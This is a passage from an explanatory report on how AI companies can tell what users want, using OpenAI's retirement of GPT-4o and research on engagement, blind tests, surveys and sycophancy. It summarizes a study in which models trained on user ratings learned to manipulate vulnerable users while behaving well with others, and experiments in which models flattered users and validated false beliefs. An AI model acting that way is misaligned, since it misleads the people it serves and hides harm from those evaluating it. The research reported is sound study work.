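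### Why use can rise while benefit falls

Usage figures can also count against a change a company made for its users' safety. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. According to four people who had access to it, Turley wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

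A drop in daily users could mean that people found GPT-5 less useful or that rival chatbots had improved. But GPT-5 was also less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, so some people may have talked to it less because it was behaving as it should. The drop alone can't distinguish between these explanations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That may be true, but it is a low standard for usefulness.

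Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to explain why usage doesn't always show what users want. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who always refills whatever guests finish will sometimes make them worse off.

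The model splits a user into two decision-makers, one deliberate and one impulsive. It was designed for social media, but we can apply it to a chatbot by treating each reply as an item in a feed. While the deliberate side still wants something from the session, each reply is worth v on average. After each reply, there is a probability q that it wants to continue. Every reply also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The impulsive side ignores all this and, with probability p, simply goes on to the next reply. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness." The averages are:

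length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company makes its chatbot steadily harder to stop using, for example by ending replies with tempting offers to continue.

| Moreishness (p) | Replies per session | Benefit to the user |
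|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions double in length while the benefit disappears. If p rises any further, the user would be better off staying away, and quits. The company would see months of growth and then suddenly lose some of its heaviest users.

The company could also have reached ten replies per session by making a better chatbot. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, the session again lasts ten replies, but now the benefit is 10. The company can't tell from session length alone which of these happened.

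Retention is only slightly more informative. In this model, people return as long as the benefit is above zero, so a fall from 5 to 2 would not lose the company any users. The model also assumes that people can judge roughly how much good a session does them, but someone may return every day to a chatbot that has convinced them they live in a simulation, and rate it highly.

A trait that keeps people talking may also make the conversation better. Warmth could be one such trait. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 toward 2.8. The benefit then increases from 5 to 6 when p reaches 0.5, falls back to 5 at 0.75 and reaches zero at about 0.9. Session length rises throughout, so a company that maximized it would go far past the point of greatest benefit.

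These numbers are invented, and a chatbot differs from a feed because people often come to it with a task and leave when it is done. Kleinberg and colleagues also count only the deliberate side's wishes as the user's real ones, which is a value judgment. Still, the basic problem doesn't depend on a greedy company. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, and it fails because it treats what they do as what they want.

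### Evidence from social media

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm chose their tweets by predicted engagement than when they saw the newest tweets first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users also said they preferred the algorithm's choices. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the tweets together and, for each one, asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

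People rated the tweets the algorithm chose 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the newest-first feed, a very small difference. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, even though its feed held their attention longer. The tweets it chose were also angrier and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

The gap is real but modest, and overall the two kinds of preference pointed in the same direction. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers surveyed each timeline at a single moment. Following stated preferences is not an obvious fix either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

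Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people value than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with those expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the values in posts the algorithm promoted were weakly negatively correlated with theirs (−0.15).

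Likes and reposts also matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. People may reply to posts that annoy them, though this explanation needs more testing because the data included only about 65 replies (6.8% of 961 reactions). X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Chatbot usage figures can mislead in a similar way, because a user who argues with a chatbot for twenty messages will look highly engaged.

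### What a short test misses

In its first statement on the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A one- or two-week test can give misleading results about the following months in several ways.

Novelty can make a new version look better than it is. A new personality may be fun in the first week and tiresome by the sixth. Learning has the opposite effect, since a model that frustrates people at first may suit them better once they have rewritten their prompts. A company can detect both effects by staggering the release. For example, it could switch one random group of users in January and another in March, then compare them in the same week of March. If the new version is much more popular with the people who have just got it than with those who have had it for two months,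 novelty is probably part of the reason.

Other effects build up too slowly for a short test to detect. A chatbot that agrees with everything may take months to damage someone's judgment or friendships. To look for such effects, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for half a year and regularly compare them with users on the new one. The comparison should cover more than usage, since usage might rise as people become more dependent on the chatbot.

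Long tests can make a worse version look better because unhappy people leave. Suppose 1,000 people get a new version, which 800 would rate 7.5 out of 10 and 200 would rate 3, for an average of 6.6. If the old version averages 7, the new one is worse. But if the 200 quit before the company sends out its survey, the new version will score 7.5 and appear better. The company therefore needs to follow everyone it originally assigned to each version, including those who leave.

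Keeping an old version running also costs money, and its users may read about the new one and feel left out. A company that releases several updates in six months will struggle to tell which one caused a difference. These are reasons to run long tests on a few important traits rather than on every update.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that rate in a test with 100,000 people in each group, the number affected would rise from 70 to 140. Even if each of the additional 70 people rated their experience five points lower on a ten-point scale, the group's average would fall by only 0.0035 points, which nobody would notice.

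Counting the cases directly would reveal the problem, since a rise from 70 to 140 is far too large to be chance. With 10,000 people in each group, however, the rise would be from 7 to 14, which could easily be chance. A small A/B test can therefore be big enough to measure preference but much too small to detect rare harm. The company also has to be looking for the harm. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in spring 2025, so it couldn't have counted these cases.

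Companies can also break results down by group, such as new and long-standing users, or people who use the chatbot for work and those who use it for companionship. If they check 40 groups using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two will show a difference by chance. They should choose the most important groups before the test and repeat it for any that seem worse off.

The right groups to compare may not be obvious. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Breaking the results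 down by age or country would not help much either, unless vulnerability correlated with one of them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products, but it shows that training on ratings can produce a model that manipulates some users while its average behavior looks fine.

### The 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, Altman wrote that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In January 2026, OpenAI justified retiring the model partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its announcement did not specify which users the percentage referred to.

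Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, took OpenAI's 0.1% figure to mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That user count may be too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day in 2025. With 300 million daily users, the figure would be 300,000, and if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, it would be 800,000. Even the lowest estimate is about 16 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection of #keep4o posts, so most of the people who chose GPT-4o each day were probably not part of the campaign.

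The number of people who used GPT-4o at all was probably larger still. If the same people chose it every day, they made up 0.1% of users. But if each person chose it once a week, perhaps for creative writing, they would have to make up 0.7% of users to produce the same daily figure.

Most users also could not choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organizations and universities also have to turn on access to older models before their members can use them. If 5% of the users in OpenAI's calculation could select GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. If only 2% could select it, the share would be 5%. OpenAI's announcement did not include the percentage of users who could select GPT-4o.

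Users who had access to GPT-4o still had to select it, because newer models were the default. An August 2025 article from The Verge, reproduced by techyes, gives OpenAI's view that average users find choosing a model "really cognitively overwhelming" and would love to have the choice made for them. If so, the default's popularity is weak evidence that people prefer it, as with Claude Code's effort setting. OpenAI also rerouted sensitive conversations, which gave people less reason to keep selecting GPT-4o.

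A more favorable explanation for the low figure is that some people may have moved to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 because those models now had what they wanted. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped both models, including their personality and their support for creative work.

OpenAI could have separated preference from habit by reversing the default for a random group of paying users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people who get GPT-5.2 by default switch to GPT-4o, and 300 of another 1,000 who get GPT-4o by default switch to GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's share would be 2% in the first group and 70% in the second. The most likely explanation would be that about 2% of users prefer GPT-4o enough to switch to it, 30% prefer GPT-5.2 enough to switch to it, and the other 68% will use whichever model they are given.

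## Blind comparisons and surveys

People who chose GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu knew which model they were getting, and many knew that OpenAI had removed it once before. Usage figures therefore can't show whether they would have preferred its replies without that knowledge. A researcher can test this by recruiting people to compare replies with the models' names hidden.

### What recruiting and blinding change

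A company that waits for complaints hears only from users who choose to complain. If it recruits people for a study instead, someone with a mild opinion counts as much as someone who would have posted ten complaints. Several of the researchers below recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Its members are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users, and probably few of them spent a year confiding in GPT-4o. But they usually join a study for the money, so their opinion of GPT-5 should have little effect on whether they take part.

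Judges in a blind comparison see only "Model A" and "Model B," so they can't vote for GPT-4o out of loyalty or against GPT-5 because thousands of posts call it cold. The comparison also doesn't take a model away from anyone, so there is no forced change to resent. But someone who has used GPT-4o every day may still prefer its style because it is familiar, even if they don't recognize the model.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

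After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Surge AI ran a double-blind test of the two models. Surge sells evaluations and training data to AI companies, so it benefits from persuading them that their models' personalities need more work. It funded the study itself, without any AI company's involvement.

Surge paid 490 evaluators, who held 850 conversations using their own prompts on personal subjects, including sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation. Both models replied under randomly assigned labels. The evaluators then chose the better response and checked both for problems such as poor emotional intelligence or sycophancy.

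They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge calls this a slight preference in one place and "a clear preference" in another. The margin of error on the five-point gap is:

1.96 × √((0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²)/850) = 0.064

The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +11 points, which includes zero. If evaluators had no overall preference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight.

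Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 850 judgments as independent. Many evaluators judged more than one conversation, and someone who likes emojis probably liked them each time. The result is too uncertain to call a "clear preference", since the interval would be about −2 to +12 if the correlation between one person's judgments was 0.3.

Surge's evidence on flattery is much stronger. Evaluators flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's, a gap far too large to be chance. The true gap may be larger, because the label was for problems, and evaluators who enjoyed the praise had no reason to use it. Evaluators also found more than half of each model's responses robotic, although GPT-4o did better. So the complaint that GPT-5 sounded robotic had some basis, but blind evaluators often had the same complaint about GPT-4o.

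Commenters had very different tastes. One wanted practical advice about dating and disliked GPT-4o's "emotional padding." Another wrote that GPT-5 had satisfied a need for logic but not a desire for connection, and that GPT-4o felt like a friend. When votes split almost evenly, people on both sides may still have strong preferences. If they do, offering a choice of styles makes more sense than looking for one best style.

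Some evaluators may also have guessed which model was which, since GPT-4o used more emojis and GPT-5 often ended with an offer that began "If you like, I can." A tester can check for this by asking evaluators to identify the models after the comparison.

The anonymous developer of a public blind-voting website, which VentureBeat covered about two weeks after the launch, told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise voters could too easily tell them apart. This made the test fairer but less like using ChatGPT, and it removed the more expansive style that many people missed in GPT-4o.

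Visitors to the site chose between pairs of answers for 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had preferred. A slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5, but selection bias is a problem here too, because people chose whether to post. A #keep4o supporter who kept picking GPT-5 might be less likely to share that result than someone who found it funny.

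Short sessions were unreliable too. A visitor with no preference had a 37.5% chance of picking the same model in at least four rounds out of five, but only about a 1% chance of doing so in at least 16 out of 20.

Surge found a small lead for GPT-4o, and the website's users reported a small lead for GPT-5. Neither result is strong enough to establish which model people prefer. But Surge's interval makes a lopsided preference unlikely among people like its evaluators, even though the posts of August 2025 suggested one.

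### What blind judges reward

Hiding a model's name doesn't stop people from rewarding superficial features. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four unnamed models side by side. The participants had all taken part in PRISM, a 2023 project that recorded what 1,500 people wanted from AI and how they rated responses from 21 models. For every additional 100 characters in a model's first reply, the odds that a participant would choose it rose by 57%.

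The researchers also used an AI model to grade the conversations for several traits on a scale of 1 to 10. At equal length, people's ratings were 2.3 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.9 points higher, about twice as much, for each extra point of specific, tailored content.

Blind judgments are also noisy. When participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, the highest-rated model also ranked first only 69% of the time.

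Three experiments from 2026 tested the appeal of flattery more directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Most (54.6%) said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. This group was especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

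Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

| Version | Final accuracy when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer |
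|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% |
| No special instructions | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% |

People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary model.

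In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American participants each make ten decisions, such as how to invest or share a sum of money, and discuss most of them with a chatbot. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. They knew that this choice would take effect for a few randomly chosen people, but not that the chatbots differed in sycophancy. Participants found a version with extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

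These results are compatible if people dislike a chatbot that challenges them but don't want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was inclined to do. They suggest that current models may already provide about as much validation as people want. The setting probably matters too, since someone who is chatting may care more about feeling understood than someone who wants to get an investment right.

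A preference for agreement isn't always a preference for flattery, because sometimes the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the replies people preferred in side-by-side comparisons were only somewhat more validating than the ones they rejected, and that the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary tone and agreement separately. Their accuracy-first version may have lost points because it disagreed with people or because of how it disagreed. The experiment therefore can't show how people would rate a model that was as warm as the sycophantic versions and as accurate as the accuracy-first one.

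### What a short test leaves out

Surge's conversations, like those in the Keemans' test of empathy, began with no shared history between the user and the model. A company could partly correct for this by continuing users' existing conversations with both models, with their permission, and having them judge the replies blind.

A blind comparison would not capture attachment to the old model itself. If someone grieving for GPT-4o can't pick out its replies in a blind test, that is good evidence that a new model could reproduce its style, but it doesn't show that the grief is a mistake or that the new model would relieve it.

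A blind test also ends before the advice has affected the user's life. The paper that found most people chose the sycophantic AI also reports that, over time, such an AI made people's interactions with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying, which nobody could have noticed in a short conversation.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys can cover subjects that a comparison of two replies can't, such as what people worry about and what they think a model should refuse to do. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the behavior of the company's models. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts whose best answer was open to debate, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. The company didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

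OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for the Spec and rejected or postponed others.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI notes that its ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and different prompts could have produced a different figure. People judged each case in isolation, so they could approve of a model writing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Because the prompts were about contested values, the results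 can't show whether people wanted GPT-4o's warmth back.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is far larger. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later sorted their answers. 19% most wanted to do better work, and 14% most wanted personal growth or emotional wellbeing, a category that included companionship.

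When asked what could go wrong, 10.8% worried that AI was too agreeable and 11.7% that it was too restricted. A model could address both worries by pushing back more on bad ideas and refusing fewer harmless requests.

An interview can get closer to a considered preference than a complaint does, because the interviewer can ask why. Some interviewees first said they wanted to automate their email, then explained when asked a follow-up question that they wanted more time with their families. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely than others to fear becoming dependent on it. If someone with both feelings had complained about losing a warm model, the company might have learned that they valued the support but not that they feared depending on it.

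Like the complaints, though, the sample is self-selected. People volunteered, and those who had given up on Claude were much less likely to take part. Anthropic also points out that it asked about hopes before concerns, which may have made the answers more positive. Some people may have been reluctant to criticize Claude when Claude was the interviewer. Social Science Space (2026) objects that an AI interviewer follows fixed instructions and misses unspoken cues that a human interviewer would respond to. Meng's formula shows that having 80,000 volunteers doesn't remove these biases.

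Anthropic also commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov weighted the answers to match the population. 48% of respondents put curing diseases in their top three from a list of 17 hopes for AI. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular choices.

This ranking doesn't show how much people who already use AI for company would miss it. Even a large general survey may include few of them. If 0.1% of a population used GPT-4o each day, a random sample of 50,000 people would contain about 50 daily users.

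A researcher can look for such people. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults to find them (Elon University, 2026). Of the 1,000, 31% had used a chatbot to think through major family decisions, and 11% had used one to consider how to vote. A chatbot company could find similar people more easily because it knows who uses its older models.

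### How survey answers go wrong

Anthropic's two studies show how much the form of a question can affect the answers. When the survey listed 20 possible harms, 64% of Americans said they were worried about job loss. In the interviews, where people had to think of their own worries, about 25% of North Americans brought up jobs or the economy. The interviewees were Claude users, who may be less worried than other people, but even among surveyed Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss. The list therefore probably accounts for much of the gap. If so, far more people would have ticked sycophancy on a list than the 10.8% who brought it up.

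People also tend to give answers that sound good. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI, yet participants in their own study gave the accuracy-first model the lowest ratings. The survey respondents may still have been sincere, since people can want the truth and dislike how a particular model delivers it.

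Another problem with surveys is that people can ask for everything without giving anything up. PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. The averages were 90 for helpful and relevant responses, 89 for factual ones and 87 for well-written ones, so a company learns little more than that people want all three.

Abstract questions make this worse. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 responses. It used a simple measure of the text for each quality, such as the number of figures and names for factual content. People who gave a quality high priority didn't reward these features noticeably more than others did. But they did favor models that other participants considered strong on that quality, so their stated priorities weren't meaningless.

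People's concrete requests predicted how they judged length, but their abstract priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. A company choosing the length of its model's answers should therefore ask users about length.

Questions about "warmth" should be just as specific. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire with separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In one test, people easily recognized chatbots that the researchers had made sycophantic. The difference in perceived uncritical agreement was larger in conversations about moral questions than in personal ones. With separate scores, a company could learn that its users miss the old model's excitement but not its agreement.

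### Questions that make people choose

Survey respondents can say they want every feature without giving anything up, so conjoint analysis makes them choose between packages of features. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) showed people eight pairs of hiring systems, which differed in features such as whether a human made the decision and how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected. People had to pick one system from each pair, even if each was better in some way. Because the researchers combined the features at random, they could calculate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

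The same method can improve a vague question about a chatbot. If a company asks, "How important is it that your assistant is warm?", most people may answer "very." It could instead ask, "Which assistant would you rather use to revise a job application?"

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Friendly and encouraging | Polite and plain |
| Serious mistakes it points out | 6 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

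Other people would see other combinations, including a friendly assistant that points out nine mistakes in ten. Suppose people choose friendly assistants 58% of the time and plain ones 42%, so friendliness is worth 16 percentage points. They choose more thorough assistants 62% of the time and less thorough ones 38%, so thoroughness is worth 24 points. If the two effects simply add, the combinations would do as follows against a randomly chosen rival.

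| Combination | How often people choose it |
|---|---|
| Friendly, 9 in 10 | 70% |
| Plain, 9 in 10 | 54% |
| Friendly, 6 in 10 | 46% |
| Plain, 6 in 10 | 30% |

On average, these people like warmth, but not enough to accept an assistant that misses three more of every ten mistakes. They would most like an assistant that is warm and also points out their mistakes, which a choice between GPT-4o and GPT-5 might never have revealed. The company should also check for a minority who care only about tone. People should try the assistants as well, because reading that an assistant points out nine mistakes in ten is less painful than being told about nine of your own.

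Another way to give answers consequences is to ask for money. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) argues that ratings predict behavior poorly because they are free, and uses an auction designed to get honest bids. Each person names the most they would pay, and a computer draws a random price. If the price is below the bid, the person buys at that price. Otherwise, they pay nothing.

Someone who thinks access to GPT-4o is worth $6 a month should bid exactly $6. If they bid $9, they could end up paying $8, and if they bid $3, they could miss the chance to buy at $4. This holds only if people really have to pay. Kirk and colleagues used hypothetical bids, and people offered 43 cents a week more for a model trained on their own preferences than for the standard one. Bids also depend on income, so a student may bid less than a lawyer even if the student cares more about the model.

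Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that could distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for accuracy. It calls for 800 Americans to answer multiple-choice questions and then rate an AI's answers, with an incentive to rate highly the kind of answer they want from an assistant. The AI agrees or disagrees with them, and is right or wrong, at random. Half of the participants learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and half learn it afterward.

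Comparing these two groups is especially useful for interpreting complaints. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that agree with them, but only until they learn the answers are wrong, the flattery works by misleading them. If the ratings stay high afterward, people like agreement even when they know the answers are wrong, which would be much better evidence of a considered preference for agreement.

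A company can also ask the same people again later. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants their own descriptions, written two years earlier, of how an AI should behave. 92% of them agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, though 47% chose to edit them. But people can easily keep endorsing a general wish for honest, helpful answers, and their preference between two particular models might change much faster.

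After a behavior change, the company could give the same people the same choice between the old and new models in the first week and again in the eighth. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people prefer the old model at first, and 120 of them prefer the new one by the eighth week. Some of the 120 may have answered carelessly one of the two times. To estimate how many, the company can ask another random group twice within a few days. If 10% of those who first prefer the old model switch in that time, carelessness would explain about 30 of the 120 switches, and most of the other 90 probably reflect a real change of mind.

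## Attachment and the liking for flattery

Even if a good survey established that a million people prefer an old model, the company would still have to decide how much that preference should count. Some of the preference may have come from using the old model, since people became attached to GPT-4o only after they had used it. People may also want something that harms them. Flattery and attachment raise these problems in different ways.

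### What flattering advice does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the writer in every case, but on average the models approved of the writer's behavior 51% of the time.

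The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from the forum, without knowing that the forum had ruled against them. Each person read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model that approved or disapproved of their actions. Afterward, they rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives the difference in average ratings between people who got approval and those who got disapproval.

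| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Of the participants who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

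People still preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusting their source more. They also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so these effects are causal. A company that chose between the two versions by users' ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to apologize.

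The experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. The preference for flattery may also be partly a dislike of criticism, which would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people didn't like extra flattery.

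Nobody knew who was right in the real quarrels. If a participant's landlord really had cheated them, they had nothing to apologize for, and the disapproving model gave them bad advice. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because many outsiders had judged those quarrels. All three experiments also measured people's intentions shortly after the advice, so they can't show whether anyone's friendship or marriage suffered.

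### Whether people notice flattery

Participants often described the flattering models as "objective," "fair" or "honest." In the second experiment, people who thought their adviser was more objective were also more strongly affected by flattery, but this is a correlation because the researchers did not control how objective the adviser seemed. The researchers also varied whether the reply was labeled as human or AI. People trusted replies labeled as AI less, but the flattery in them had just as strong an effect.

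Yet in tests of the Social Sycophancy Scale, people easily recognized chatbots that researchers had made sycophantic. Effusive praise may be easier to spot than agreement. The flattery in "What a brilliant question!" is obvious, but a woman who reads that she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding would need to know what a candid adviser would have told her to recognize flattery. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an omission that is hard to notice.

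Even people who care about honest disagreement may be poor judges of whether they are getting it. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) quotes a user named Kay, who says her AI husband "isn't afraid to tell me no." She may be right, but many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought a model was being honest when it took their side. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, told Axios that sycophancy was the hardest problem to solve in companion AI.

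Users who sincerely complain that a new model is "less honest" or "less helpful" may be reacting to a model that agrees with them less. The company can't find this out by asking them whether they want flattery, because hardly anyone who thinks they were getting good advice will say yes.

### Whether warmth can come without flattery

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied tone and approval separately. Half the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Approval affected how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how they rated the reply and whether they would come back, but tone made no significant difference to any of these. The only significant effect of tone was that approval increased people's trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm, and that result was barely significant.

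So a writer can separate warmth from flattery, and people in this experiment liked the approval rather than the warmth. A company therefore can't make flattery harmless by making its model colder. That would remove the warmth that many users enjoy and leave the bad advice in place. But participants read only one reply about an imaginary quarrel, and tone probably matters more to someone who talks to the same model every evening.

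Separating the two in training is harder. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer, trying to change only their tone. The warm versions were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs than the originals. An early version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which call for empathy, reassurance and an informal style in the training examples while keeping every factual detail and the core content unchanged.

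The models nevertheless learned more than a tone of voice. This may be because the instructions also called for validating users' feelings, which can be close to validating their beliefs. A model that learns to sympathize with "I'm so upset that my boss is reading my emails" may also learn to accept that the boss is reading them. This result comes from one way of adding warmth, and others may do less damage. OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer in November 2025, as Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reported. After a change like that, a company should test whether the model is as accurate and as willing to disagree as it was before.

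### What happens when a companion changes

Attachment doesn't depend on flattery, since people can be devoted to a companion that argues with them. Researchers have studied attachment most closely in users of Replika, an app whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. In February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors, the app's developer removed erotic role-play without warning. Chatbots that used to flirt began replying "let's change the subject."

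De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, but did not rise this way in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, so even in this community, far more posts mentioned refunds than mental health problems.

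The update very probably caused the uproar, but the posts don't prove that it damaged anyone's health. The people who posted in February may not have been the same people who posted in January. The emotion-detecting software was also unreliable. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labeled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked that sadness to the total loss of a Replika.

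To test for cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update after which the companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected the user. Some participants read that they could go back to the original. All participants then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
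| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so coldness caused the higher ratings, although the grief was imagined. The option to go back removed only about a quarter of that grief. Among people whose companion had not changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. In another experiment, with 302 users, people expected to mourn slightly more after an update that only made their companion better at understanding language than after no change (21 points compared with 14). Even a real improvement can therefore cause some feeling of loss.

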